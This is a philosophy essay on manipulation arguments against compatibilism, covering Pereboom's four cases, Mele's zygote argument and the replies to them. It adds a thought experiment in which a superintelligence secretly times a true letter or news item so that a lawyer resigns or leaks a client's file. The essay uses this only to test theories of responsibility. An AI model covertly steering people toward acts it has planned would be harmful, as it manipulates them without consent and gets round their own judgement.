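# Manipulation arguments against compatibilism and a superintelligence that arranges circumstances

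## Determinism, compatibilism and the case of an arranger

Manipulation arguments are meant to show that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely or is to blame for what they do. Philosophers who make these arguments describe a person whose act somebody else planned and secured, often by secretly altering the person's brain, and invite the reader to agree that this person is not to blame. They then argue that determinism would leave ordinary people in no better position. The two best-known versions come from Derk Pereboom, whose character Plum kills after neuroscientists stimulate his brain, and Alfred Mele, whose character Ernie grows from a zygote that the goddess Diana made so that he would perform a particular act thirty years later.

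These manipulators work on the person, or on the cell that becomes the person. An agent that could predict people well enough could instead leave their minds alone and pick the situations they meet, knowing what they would choose in each. Such an agent is an arranger. Whether an arranger takes away anyone's freedom or responsibility depends on what freedom and responsibility require, which compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about.

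### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) defines it more exactly as the thesis that a full description of the world at one moment, together with a full statement of the laws, entails a full description of every other moment. Some people think quantum physics has refuted determinism, and others dispute this. The argument about free will does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what would follow if determinism were true.

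Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens later. People in a deterministic world still deliberate, and their decisions still affect what happens, so determinism is different from fate, though people often confuse the two. A world could be deterministic even if no creature in it could ever learn enough to predict next week. There might also be truths about what people will do in a world whose laws leave their acts open. An arranger needs to know what people would choose, and determinism alone does not provide that knowledge. Nor would such knowledge obviously be impossible if determinism were false.

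### The positions

Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that they cannot. Older writers mostly used both terms only for claims about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does the same, because someone might believe in free will and still think, for separate reasons, that nobody is ever morally responsible. Pereboom and many other recent writers frame the dispute around responsibility, which is also what manipulation arguments mostly concern.

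Incompatibilists disagree about whether anybody is free. Libertarians hold that people sometimes act freely and that such acts are not determined. Hard determinists hold that determinism is true and so nobody is free. Pereboom belongs to neither camp. He thinks determinism would rule out the freedom that deserved blame requires, and that the kinds of indeterminism most libertarians rely on would not restore it. So a successful manipulation argument would show that compatibilism is false, but not that libertarianism is true.

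Incompatibilists see determinism as a threat for two main reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contains a separate argument for each. The first is that if determinism is true, only one future is possible, so nobody could have done anything other than what they did. The second is that, if determinism is true, conditions sufficient for a person's act were in place before the person was born, which makes it hard to see how the person could be the act's ultimate source.

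In 1969 Harry Frankfurt weakened the worry about alternatives with an example that many philosophers still find persuasive. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot and will manipulate Jones if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing, and Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as blameworthy as any other murderer. The example is still disputed, but it persuaded many compatibilists to stop defending the ability to do otherwise and to focus on how the act actually came about, which is also the focus of manipulation arguments.

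### Deserved blame

The sense of "responsible" at issue here concerns desert. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, define being morally responsible for an act as deserving praise or blame for it. They set aside other senses, such as the causal one in which a hurricane is responsible for a ruined city, and the one in which a surgeon has a duty to a patient. The desert they mean is what they call basic desert, which does not depend on any good that blaming might do. In Pereboom's formula, quoted in the *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, the agent would deserve blame or praise "just because she has performed the action", given that she understood its moral status.

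This definition narrows what an incompatibilist has to prove and what a compatibilist would have to give up if the proof succeeded. Caruso and Pereboom deny that anyone has ever deserved blame in this basic sense, but they still accept asking a wrongdoer for an explanation, demanding an apology and pressing for reform, because the effects of these practices can justify them. Someone who accepts a manipulation argument could therefore keep doing all three.

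Manipulation arguments also concern only direct responsibility, meaning responsibility for an act that does not depend on being responsible for an earlier one. They leave aside cases like drunk driving, where a driver who can no longer control the car may be to blame for the crash because he was to blame for the drinking.

### What compatibilists ask for

Compatibilists must explain what separates free acts from unfree ones, since in a deterministic world both have causes that date from before anyone was born. Thomas Hobbes gave the simplest answer, that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wants. This counts too many acts as free, because someone acting on hallucinations may be doing what he wants with nothing stopping him.

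Frankfurt held that a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. On his view, an addict who hates her craving but gives in to it does not take the drug freely, while an addict who is glad of her craving does, even though neither could resist.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is in control of an act when it comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons (summarised in Fischer 2006, *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*). The mechanism is whatever process produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation. It is responsive if, given good reasons to act otherwise, a person using it would recognise them in a sensible pattern and would act on at least some of them. Whether the mechanism is the person's own depends on the past. People make a mechanism their own as they grow up, by coming to see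 that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices.

A person in a deterministic world can meet any of these conditions, which is why compatibilists like them. But a manipulated person can apparently meet all or most of them too. If neuroscientists can install a desire, they can also install a second desire in favour of the first, without damaging the victim's capacity to weigh reasons.

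### The argument in general form

*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, by Cyr, adapts a case of Mele's. Beth is a gifted student with friends and hobbies. Her professor wants her to do nothing but study, fails to persuade her, and has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth wakes up surprised by how much she wants to work. She weighs the reasons, decides to miss a camping trip she had planned, and offends the friends who were expecting her. She did what she wanted, endorsed that desire, and thought about it first, but many people still judge that her friends should not blame her.

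From a case like Beth's the argument needs two premises. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, state them roughly as follows:

1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for the act.
2. No difference that matters to freedom or responsibility separates the manipulated person from ordinary people in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do, and compatibilism is false.

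Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, so a compatibilist must reject at least one of them. Compatibilists who give a hard-line reply deny the first premise and say that Beth is responsible, however strange that sounds. Those who give a soft-line reply deny the second premise. They agree that Beth is not responsible, but say that something sets her apart from ordinary determined people. Several philosophers give a hard-line reply to one case and a soft-line reply to another.

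Soft-line replies seem natural for Beth, because the neuroscientists rewrote her values without her consent, and nobody does that to most of us. But the incompatibilist can change the story until that difference is gone, which De Marco and Cyr describe as a worry about soft-line replies in general. If the objection is that someone tampered with Beth's existing values, the incompatibilist can move the planning to before the victim has any values, as in Ernie's case. Beth and Plum are victims of mid-life manipulation, in which someone changes the mind of a person who already exists. Ernie is a product of original design, in which Diana creates him so that he will later do what she planned, and then leaves him alone.

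If both premises are true, the argument shows only that responsibility and determinism are incompatible. An incompatibilist who also claims that determinism is what takes responsibility away has to argue for that separately. Philosophers can also use a manipulation case more narrowly, to show that a single account such as Frankfurt's leaves something out.

### Mara and the letter

Mara is a lawyer. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at reasoning and prediction, wants her to become a teacher. A former teacher of hers has written her an honest letter, and the superintelligence can choose which of 100 evenings the letter reaches her. On five of those evenings she would read it, reflect and resign, while on the other 95 she would read it and stay a lawyer. The superintelligence knows which five these are and picks one of them, and Mara resigns.

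Nothing in the letter is false, and the arranger does not touch her brain. If the evening had been picked at random, with all 100 equally likely, the probability of her resigning would have been one in twenty. The arranger raises it to certainty without changing what she reads. A slow postal service could have delivered the same letter on the same evening, and she would still have resigned.

Suppose first that Mara's world is deterministic and that the superintelligence knows enough about her to work out what she would do on each evening. She then meets every condition described above. She does what she wants, and she is glad to be someone who can be moved by the thought of teaching. Had the letter mentioned that the local schools were dismissing staff, she would have taken that into account and perhaps stayed where she was. If a decision that goes one way on five evenings and the other way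 on 95 is too fragile to be a proper response to reasons, then so are plenty of ordinary decisions that depend on when a question happens to come up. And if fragility excuses Mara, it would excuse her equally when the letter arrived by accident, so an objection based on fragility doesn't concern the arranger.

The arranger's influence on Mara also differs from everyday manipulation. Cyr separates cases like Beth's from deception, playing on someone's emotions, coercion by threat and "nudging", which means steering people subtly towards an option. The arranger does not lie to Mara or threaten her. A nudge is the closest of these, but it usually makes a choice somewhat more likely across many people, whereas the arranger knows what Mara in particular will do.

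That knowledge makes the arranger similar to Diana. Robert Kane, a libertarian, coined the phrase "covert non-constraining control" for cases in which a person does what he wants, but a controller has secretly ensured that he wants only what the controller planned. De Marco and Cyr count Plum and Ernie as examples. Mara's case partly fits the description. She unknowingly decides as another agent planned, but the arranger did not give her the values that guided her answer to the letter. She already had them, and the arranger chose when to act.

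Three changes to the story affect which questions it raises. In the first, Mara's act is wrong. The arranger wants a client's file made public, and it times a true piece of news so that Mara, after reflection, leaks the file. Resigning from a law firm is not blameworthy, so only this version directly raises the question of whether Mara deserves blame.

In the second, the arranger picks situations throughout her life, such as which teachers she has, which books she comes across and which friendships last. She responds to each in her own way, but by the time the letter comes, the values she brings to it are the product of thousands of selections, so it is much harder to say that the arranger merely found those values in her.

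In the third case, the letter comes with a plain statement that a superintelligence chose this evening because it predicted she would resign on it. The arranger has to allow for her reading that statement when it makes the prediction, so it needs an evening on which she would still resign. Her resignation remains certain even though the arrangement is no longer secret.

Philosophers who think that manipulation destroys responsibility disagree about why. On some accounts, only the person's psychology at the time of the act matters. On others, which the supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* classes as historical, it also matters how that psychology came about, much as a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Many historical accounts appeal to bypassing, which means giving people values without engaging their capacity to assess them. Other philosophers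 emphasise that the act carried out another agent's plan. Mara's mind was in order when she decided, and in the basic story nobody bypassed her judgement, but she did carry out another agent's plan.

Is this arranger relevantly like the manipulators in the arguments, so that whatever excuses Plum or Ernie would also excuse Mara? And if responsibility depends on a person's history, does anything in Mara's history remove her responsibility?

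## Pereboom's four-case argument

Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms. White for personal advantage, and kills her. Plum's reasoning and decision are the same in each case, and only their causes change. In the first case, neuroscientists cause his reasoning by pressing a button, and in the last it has the ordinary causes that any decision would have in a deterministic world. Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum in the first case and then to find no later case where they can start blaming him.

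### The four cases

The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* lists the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed, and Plum meets them in all four cases. He acts in character, because selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him, and the desire that moves him is not irresistible. Pereboom takes both conditions from David Hume. Plum also wants to be moved by that desire, as Frankfurt requires. He responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require, because he would not have decided on the killing if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He also has the general ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them, as R. Jay Wallace requires, and he usually does so when the opposing selfish reasons are weak.

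The cases themselves, in the 2014 version, run as follows.

In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Plum often reasons selfishly on his own, but he would not have been selfish enough to kill White if they had not pressed the button.

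In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly often, but not always. They intend that he will decide to kill White when he reaches his present circumstances.

In Case 3, the community Plum grows up in shapes his character, and no neuroscientists are involved. The community encourages self-interest and violence more than ours does, though it also teaches some morality. Its training makes him exactly as selfish as he is in the other cases, and is complete before he is old enough to resist or change it. With that character, in these circumstances, he is bound to decide as he does.

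In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature together ensure that he is often selfish and that he decides to kill White.

### From one case to the next

Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum does not deserve blame in Case 1. He then challenges the compatibilist to find a difference between two neighbouring cases that would justify excusing Plum in the earlier one and blaming him in the later one. The obvious difference between Cases 1 and 2 is time, and Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to blame Plum merely because the neuroscientists acted forty years before the murder rather than a few seconds before it. In Case 3, training replaces the programming of Case 2. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) makes this step easier to accept by describing conditioning as a sort of programming spread out over time.

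Many compatibilists will want to excuse Plum in the first three cases but not in Case 4, because only in the first three did other people make him reason as he does. William Lycan objected to an older manipulation argument in this way. He said that the victim troubles us because he is someone else's puppet, and he suggested adding a condition that free people are not puppets, though he admitted that it looked somewhat ad hoc. Matt King's later version of the objection needs no new condition. King argues that if readers excuse Plum because somebody manipulated him, their verdict gives them no reason to excuse a man whom nobody manipulated.

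Pereboom answers with another case, in which a machine produces the same states in Plum as the neuroscientists did in Case 1 or Case 2, but the machine arose spontaneously and nobody designed it. He thinks Plum is still not responsible. If so, the readers who excused Plum earlier were not relying on the presence of another agent, or at least did not need to. Matheson calls this extra case pivotal because without it the objection about puppets would block the last step. Philosophers still dispute what such natural force cases show.

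The machine case has no manipulator, but a machine still interferes with Plum's brain, while in Case 3 other people influence him without such interference. A compatibilist could accept Pereboom's verdict on both cases, hold that either kind of influence is enough to excuse Plum, and still blame him in Case 4, where neither is present. Pereboom anticipated something like this in his 2001 book, *Living Without Free Will*. He imagined a compatibilist rule that people are not responsible for what agents or machines manipulate them into doing, and called it ad hoc because its only justification would be that it saves compatibilism. His objection would fail if compatibilists could justify the rule independently, for example by explaining what both kinds of influence do to a person's capacity to assess his own values.

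### The best explanation

Pereboom argues from the first three cases to Case 4 by inference to the best explanation. In all four cases, a deterministic process that began with factors beyond Plum's control produced his decision. Pereboom thinks this explains why Plum is not responsible in Cases 1 to 3 better than a separate excuse for each case would. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. The verdicts on the first three cases do not entail this conclusion, so the argument can fail even if they are all correct, because someone may find a better explanation for them.

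Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, writes the argument as a deduction. Plum is not responsible in Case 1. No difference between neighbouring cases could explain, in a principled way, why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one. So he is not responsible in Case 4. The deduction is valid, but the second premise rules out any relevant difference, and rejecting the differences proposed so far cannot alone establish that. The appeal to a common cause gives positive support for that premise.

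Matheson thinks Pereboom doesn't need that support. In his view, a reader who excuses Plum in the machine case has no grounds left for refusing to excuse him in Case 4, and an incompatibilist only has to show that determined people are not responsible, not why. Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, points out that Pereboom would then lose his claim that determinism is the reason they are not responsible.

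It is open to doubt whether determinism is the reason Plum isn't responsible. Mele changed Case 2 so that every few seconds there is a tiny chance that the program will incapacitate Plum. It never does, and Plum kills White as before. The program no longer guarantees the killing, but this small risk hardly seems enough to make him responsible. Pereboom can agree, because he claims only that determination by factors beyond a person's control is sufficient to rule out responsibility. But an explanation that also covered Mele's case would arguably be better. Mickelson and Neil Levy favour constitutive luck, meaning luck in the traits and dispositions that make someone the kind of person they are. Nobody creates himself from nothing, so on this explanation nobody could ever act freely, whether or not the laws of nature were deterministic, and both compatibilism and libertarianism would be false.

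### Objections to Case 1

The argument works only if readers excuse Plum in Case 1 even though he is an agent who makes a decision. If he is not really deciding anything, compatibilists can excuse him too, for a reason that does not apply to Case 4. Pereboom has revised Case 1 more than once, most importantly to address this problem.

Pereboom first published the argument in 1995, reviving one that Richard Taylor had made in 1963. In the 2001 version of Case 1, he specified that Plum's reasoning meets the standard for responsiveness to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book, so that compatibilists could not simply reply that Plum falls short of it. In that version, the neuroscientists created Plum and control his reasoning by "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". Several critics, including Fischer, Mele and Lynne Rudder Baker, doubted that a person controlled this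 way would be an agent.

Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, turned the doubt into a dilemma. (Demetriou is Mickelson's earlier name.) Pereboom wants the neuroscientists to produce Plum's every state and Plum to regulate his own behaviour, and she asks how both could be true. If the neuroscientists only pass signals faithfully from each of his states to the next, like a prosthesis, or if his own states would have been enough to produce the murder without them, then Plum does what he would have done anyway, and a compatibilist can say he is responsible. If the neuroscientists make him do something he would not otherwise have done, readers will excuse him, but he no longer regulates his own behaviour, so he fails the compatibilist conditions he was supposed to meet.

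Demetriou locates the problem in the causal links between Plum's thoughts. If the neuroscientists cause each of his states directly, none of those states causes the next. Plum's experience could be just like an ordinary murderer's, but he would not be reasoning his way to a decision. In Case 4 his earlier thoughts do cause his later ones, and determinism doesn't stop them from being his reasoning. Any compatibilist can appeal to this difference, because all compatibilists agree that a responsible person must at least be an agent.

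Matheson replies that the neuroscientists don't need to cut those links. Having just made Plum start reasoning selfishly, they would be foolish to disable the thought they had induced. They can monitor what it leads to and add only what is missing, as a friend might keep badgering someone who has agreed to do something but could still change his mind. Thoughts always need outside help to produce other thoughts. For example, a hungry man decides to eat cake partly because there is a cake in his fridge. The neuroscientists' first intervention does override whatever Plum was thinking about before, but so would the sound of a window being smashed, and people don't stop being agents when they hear such a sound.

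This seems a coherent reading of the 2001 case, and Matheson, a compatibilist himself, still cannot accept that Plum is responsible. But the more Plum's own thoughts contribute, the less clear it is that the neuroscientists' contribution excuses him. Matheson raises much the same worry about the version that replaced the 2001 case.

In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists press the button once, and Plum then reasons his way to the murder. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says the manipulation has to leave Plum an agent while making it plausible that he is not responsible. Brief outside influences alter people's reasoning all the time without destroying their agency. For example, people judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell in the room, and disappointing news tends to make them behave worse. Matheson thinks this revision was unnecessary and conceded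 too much. The new Plum is already the sort of man who reasons selfishly, and a motivational poster might have been enough to lead him to murder. Compatibilists wouldn't excuse him because of a poster, so it is hard to see why they should excuse him because of the button.

Pereboom was replying to Fischer's *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*. Fischer would excuse Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, because he thinks Plum does not own the mechanism behind his decision when neuroscientists intervene directly. He also worries that the neuroscientists' button might in effect make Plum act on something irresistible.

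Pereboom meets the second concern by making the manipulation only as strong as it needs to be. He imagines that the neuroscientists can measure the selfishness of Plum's reasoning in units, and that 15 units are just enough to guarantee the decision. More would be expensive, so they induce exactly 15. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, or that he was getting an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have required 16 units, and he would not have decided to kill White. So he would have resisted the influence in only slightly different circumstances. On ownership, Pereboom points out that someone who behaves badly after hearing that the home team lost is still using his own powers of reasoning. If a momentary outside influence made those powers no longer his, ordinary people would lose responsibility far more often than Fischer would accept.

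Eddy Nahmias suggested a further reason why readers might treat Case 1 differently. They may assume that if Plum had been a better man, the neuroscientists would simply have made him more selfish, whereas nothing in Case 4 would have compensated for his better character. Pereboom therefore adds that the equipment cannot deliver more than 15 units. He accepts that some readers may now hesitate to excuse Plum, but reminds them that the neuroscientists still calculated correctly that 15 units would guarantee the murder. He also grants that the argument is not "rationally coercive", since a compatibilist can consider Case 1 and still blame Plum without being irrational. Michael McKenna starts from Case 4 and reasons back to Case 1. Pereboom thinks the cases are most likely to influence people who have not yet taken a side.

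Buckareff argues that even one press of the button destroys Plum's agency. He starts from a familiar problem in the philosophy of action: a desire or intention can cause what the person wanted, but in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on the end of his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, so he does not let go intentionally. Christopher Peacocke described a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and then chooses to produce the matching movements in that person's body. Many philosophers hold that the person does not act in that case either, because what happens is up to the neurophysiologist.

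Buckareff thinks Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists step in to ensure that he decides the way they want. On Buckareff's account, an exercise of intentional agency is a process that the person both starts and guides to its end, and here Plum starts the process but the neuroscientists guide it. In Case 4 nobody else guides it, so determinism leaves Plum's agency intact. Buckareff thinks the home team example does not help Pereboom, because the disappointed fan is responding to something in his surroundings, and nobody is using the news to bring about a particular decision.

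Pereboom's undesigned machine is a problem for this diagnosis. Buckareff allows a device to take the place of the neuroscientists because it carries out its designer's intentions, but a machine without a designer carries out nobody's intentions. Anyone who thinks such a machine would excuse Plum just as well needs a different explanation of why he is excused.

The argument could also begin with Case 2. Demetriou thinks that Case 2 has the same fault as Case 1 if the program steers Plum from moment to moment. She concedes that her objection fails if the neuroscientists only give Plum the make-up that any newly created person would need to function, and then leave him alone. Plum would then closely resemble Mele's Ernie, and Demetriou considers the resulting argument new and better. Buckareff doesn't claim that his objection covers Cases 2 and 3, though he suspects that most of the argument's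 intuitive force comes from Case 1. If the critics are right about Case 1, Pereboom loses his most striking example but can still make the argument.

### Where Mara fits

Mickelson points out that the number of cases is not fixed and that Pereboom can add more to meet new objections. The version of Mara's case in which well-timed news leads her to leak a client's file could be added to the series.

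Mara most resembles Plum in Case 3, since both are influenced through experience. But Plum's community doesn't plan White's murder, which is one result of its training children to be selfish. Mara's arranger, like the neuroscientists, plans a particular act. It picks the evening because it knows that she will leak the file if she hears the news then.

| Case | How the influence reaches the person | Who intends the act |
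|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A button alters Plum's brain as he starts to deliberate | The neuroscientists |
| Case 1 with the machine | The machine alters his brain in the same way | Nobody |
| Case 2 | Programming at the start of his life | The neuroscientists |
| Mara | True news on a chosen evening | The arranger |
| Case 3 | Training in childhood | Nobody |
| Case 4 | The ordinary causes of character and choice | Nobody |

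Pereboom makes two changes between Case 2 and Case 3. He replaces programming with training, and he removes the plan to have White killed. Mara's case separates these changes because it keeps the plan but drops the programming, especially if the arranger has been picking her situations since childhood. A compatibilist who excuses Plum in Case 2 and blames him in Case 3 therefore has to say which change matters. If it is the programming, Mara is as blameworthy as Plum in Case 3, but if it is the plan, she has the same excuse as Plum in Case 2.

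Pereboom's revisions have also made Case 1 more like Mara's. Fifteen units are enough only because Plum has had no good news that day, and someone who controlled his mail could have made sure of that. Matheson suggests moving the manipulation outside Plum's brain, with a poison to start the selfish reasoning and inaudible sounds to keep it going. These would still affect Plum without giving him anything to think about, whereas the arranger gives Mara a fact and leaves her to decide what to do about it.

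Demetriou's objection gives Mara no excuse, since her thoughts cause one another in the normal way. The implications of Buckareff's account are less clear. Mara responds to the news herself and guides her own deliberation, as he requires. But he says the football fan remains an agent partly because nobody intended and foresaw the fan's decision, whereas somebody did intend and foresee Mara's.

If every step of Pereboom's argument holds and Mara's world is deterministic, she does not deserve blame for leaking the file. She would deserve no more blame if the same news had reached her on the same evening by accident, so the arranger is not what excuses her. A colleague who leaked a file when no one had arranged the circumstances would not deserve blame either. Anyone who thinks Mara has an excuse her colleague lacks has to reject Pereboom's claim that the presence of another agent makes no difference.

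## Mele's zygote argument

Mele published the zygote argument in his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*. It uses one case instead of Pereboom's four, and the planner does all her work before the person she is planning for exists. Schlosser reports in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that many philosophers consider Mele's argument the strongest manipulation argument against compatibilism.

### Diana and Ernie

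Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the present state of the universe that if she creates a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms inside a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring the event about. So she makes the zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks over what to do, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it for that reason, bringing about the event.

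Ernie is in excellent mental health and regularly uses his great self-control. He deliberates reliably, his beliefs are good enough for the purpose, and none of his relevant attitudes came from compulsion or coercion. Mele adds that if Ernie has any values he could not give up, they play no part in this act. Ernie therefore meets conditions that Mele has proposed as enough for acting freely in a deterministic world. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, supposes that Ernie also meets every other condition compatibilists have suggested, so far as the conditions are consistent with one another. Soon after presenting the case, Mele changed it so that Diana plans everything Ernie ever does, and Kearns adopts this change. Otherwise someone could say that Ernie is at least responsible for the acts she did not plan.

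The argument then runs as follows, partly in Mele's words:

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything he does, "because of the way his zygote was produced in his deterministic universe".
2. As far as the freedom and responsibility of the resulting person are concerned, no significant difference separates the origin of Ernie's zygote from "the way any normal human zygote comes to exist" in such a universe.
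3. "So determinism precludes free action and moral responsibility."

To defend the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe, in which the same zygote forms in Mary at the same moment by ordinary conception. Ernie lives exactly the same life there. He had no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, what the rest of the world was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are. It is hard to see how he could be responsible in one universe and not in the other. Mele points out that this reasoning does not favour incompatibilism on its own, because Ernie might be responsible in both.

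Mele is undecided about the first premise, so he takes no side on the conclusion. Mickelson (2015) notes in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* that Mele does not share the intuition that Ernie lacks responsibility, yet Mele says the argument is a large part of why he does not endorse compatibilism. He sees no way to reject the second premise and advises compatibilists to attack the first.

### Original design

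Mele calls this an original-design argument. He thinks that, strictly speaking, one can manipulate only what already exists, and Ernie did not exist when Diana started work. Kearns accepts the idea of manipulating someone who does not yet exist, but adds that the argument does not depend on the word "manipulation".

Diana's method gives compatibilists much less to object to than brain tampering does. The neuroscientists changed values that Beth already had, whereas Ernie had none to change. In Pereboom's first case, the neuroscientists interfere just before Plum deliberates, so critics can ask whether the decision is really his. Nobody interferes with Ernie after conception. His thoughts cause one another in the normal way, which answers Demetriou's objection. He also grows up among other people, so he can have the upbringing that Fischer and Ravizza require before a mechanism counts as a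 person's own. Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1 for lacking such ownership, but accepts in *The Zygote Argument remixed* that Ernie can meet the condition.

The zygote argument's less invasive manipulation has a drawback for incompatibilists. A reader who readily excuses Plum when someone presses a button may be much less sure about excusing a healthy thirty-year-old man whom nobody has interfered with since his conception.

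### What the premises establish

Mickelson objects that the argument is invalid because its conclusion goes beyond its premises. The conclusion that determinism precludes free action means that determinism is what takes freedom away. But both premises could be true even if the determinism of Ernie's universe had nothing to do with his lack of freedom. They entail only that freedom and determinism never occur together. Similarly, nobody who lives in Paris can fly by flapping their arms, but living in Paris isn't what prevents it, since nobody elsewhere can either.

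Mele has revised the argument several times. In 2012 he dropped the "because" clause from the first premise and restricted the conclusion to human beings who develop from normal human zygotes, but he still wrote that determinism "precludes" responsibility. Mickelson raised her objection that year while commenting on his paper at a workshop in Budapest. In the version he published in 2013, Mele concludes only that no human being who grows from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is ever morally responsible. Mickelson accepts that this follows from the premises. In 2019 he restated the second premise as a conditional (if Ernie is not responsible, no such human being is), which makes the argument obviously valid.

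The revised conclusion is all that most incompatibilists need, because it contradicts compatibilism. Mickelson reserves the word "incompatibilism" for the stronger claim that determinism is what makes people unfree. She thinks a manipulation argument can establish that claim only if it includes an inference to the best explanation, like Pereboom's.

Gabriel De Marco agreed that the original argument was invalid and proposed two repairs. One was to weaken the conclusion, as Mele had already done. The other was to keep the original conclusion and add a third premise, that it is possible for somebody to act freely. If people can be free in some worlds but never in deterministic ones, determinism seems to be what prevents their freedom. In *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, Mickelson (2020) replies that the three premises still don't explain why nobody is free when determinism is true, which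 could be a brute fact. She also thinks the new premise makes the argument look better than it is, because it rules out, without discussion, every explanation on which nobody could be free in any world. Her reply seems right as a point of logic, but someone who already believes that people could be free in an indeterministic world will find it natural to blame determinism, even if the premises don't entail that conclusion.

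One explanation that De Marco's premise excludes is constitutive luck, which Mickelson also favours in Plum's case. She develops it using Galen Strawson's Basic Argument. Strawson reasons that people act as they do because of what they are like, so to be truly responsible for their acts they would have to be responsible for what they are like. That would require a first act in which they created their own nature out of nothing, which not even a god could do. On Mickelson's version of the zygote argument, Ernie is unfree for this reason, and determinism matters to the story only because it lets readers trace his act neatly back to a cell whose properties he did not choose. If this diagnosis is correct, compatibilists are wrong to think that determined people can be free, but determinism is not what makes them unfree, because they would lack freedom without it too.

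### Diana's part in the verdict

Kearns asks whether Diana's planning does any work in making Ernie unfree, and argues that the zygote argument fails whichever way an incompatibilist answers.

Suppose first that Diana's planning helps make Ernie unfree. If planning and determinism together make him unfree, then determinism alone may not be enough, and his case differs significantly from that of an ordinary determined person. The second premise is then false. An incompatibilist could say instead that planning would make him unfree even without determinism. To test that claim, Kearns adapts the change that Mele made to Pereboom's Case 2. Diana's universe is now indeterministic, and her design carries the same small, recurring risk of incapacitating Ernie. It never does, so he does everything she planned. Even if readers think he is unfree here, they no longer have the reason for comparing him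 with ordinary determined people. Mele defended the comparison by pointing out that the past and the laws, over which Ernie had no say, settled everything he did in both of Mele's universes, but they do not settle everything he does in Kearns's.

Suppose instead that Diana's planning does no work. Then it should be possible to leave it out, or to have it go wrong, and still find it intuitive that Ernie is unfree. Kearns offers four deterministic stories to show that this is not so:

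- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life quite unlike the one she planned.
- Diana makes Ernie without planning or predicting anything he will do.
- Ernie carries out her plan, but only because he has found out that she made him and is grateful.
- A slight miscalculation leads Ernie to discover the plan, and he rebels and lives differently.

Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would say that Ernie is unfree in these stories. If so, readers who excuse the original Ernie are reacting to the fact that someone secretly and successfully planned his life, which is not true of ordinary determined people. Kearns does not say whether the original Ernie is free, only that if Ernie is not, we have been given no good reason to think the rest of us are unfree too.

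However, the stories may be weaker evidence than they seem. The rebel's defiance was just as inevitable as his obedience would have been, and a reader who admires him may have stopped thinking about that.

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Patrick Todd accepts that Diana's planning does not contribute to making Ernie unfree, but says it helps people see that he is unfree. Todd imagines that Diana forgets what she did and starts to worry about how Ernie will choose. Her worry could not make him any freer than he was while she remembered, so her earlier confidence was a sign that he was unfree and did not make him so.

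Schlosser answers with a second dilemma, which divides the story into an ordinary deterministic part and an added part about Diana. If the added part helps to make Ernie unfree, determinism alone has not been shown to do so. If it merely prompts the judgement that he is unfree, readers should start to doubt that judgement, because they have no independent reason to think that the deterministic part makes it true. The added part would then be like the dye that engineers brush onto metal to reveal cracks. The dye does not cause the cracks, but an engineer needs some reason to believe that it collects only where there is one. Todd's distinction is sound, and it shows how a story about a planner could reveal something about people whose lives nobody planned. Kearns's four stories were meant to test whether the zygote story does reveal this or merely prompts the judgement that Ernie is unfree.

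Schlosser later drops his own dilemma because it splits the story in two, and he thinks the problem with Ernie comes from how the parts fit together. He keeps Kearns's dilemma.

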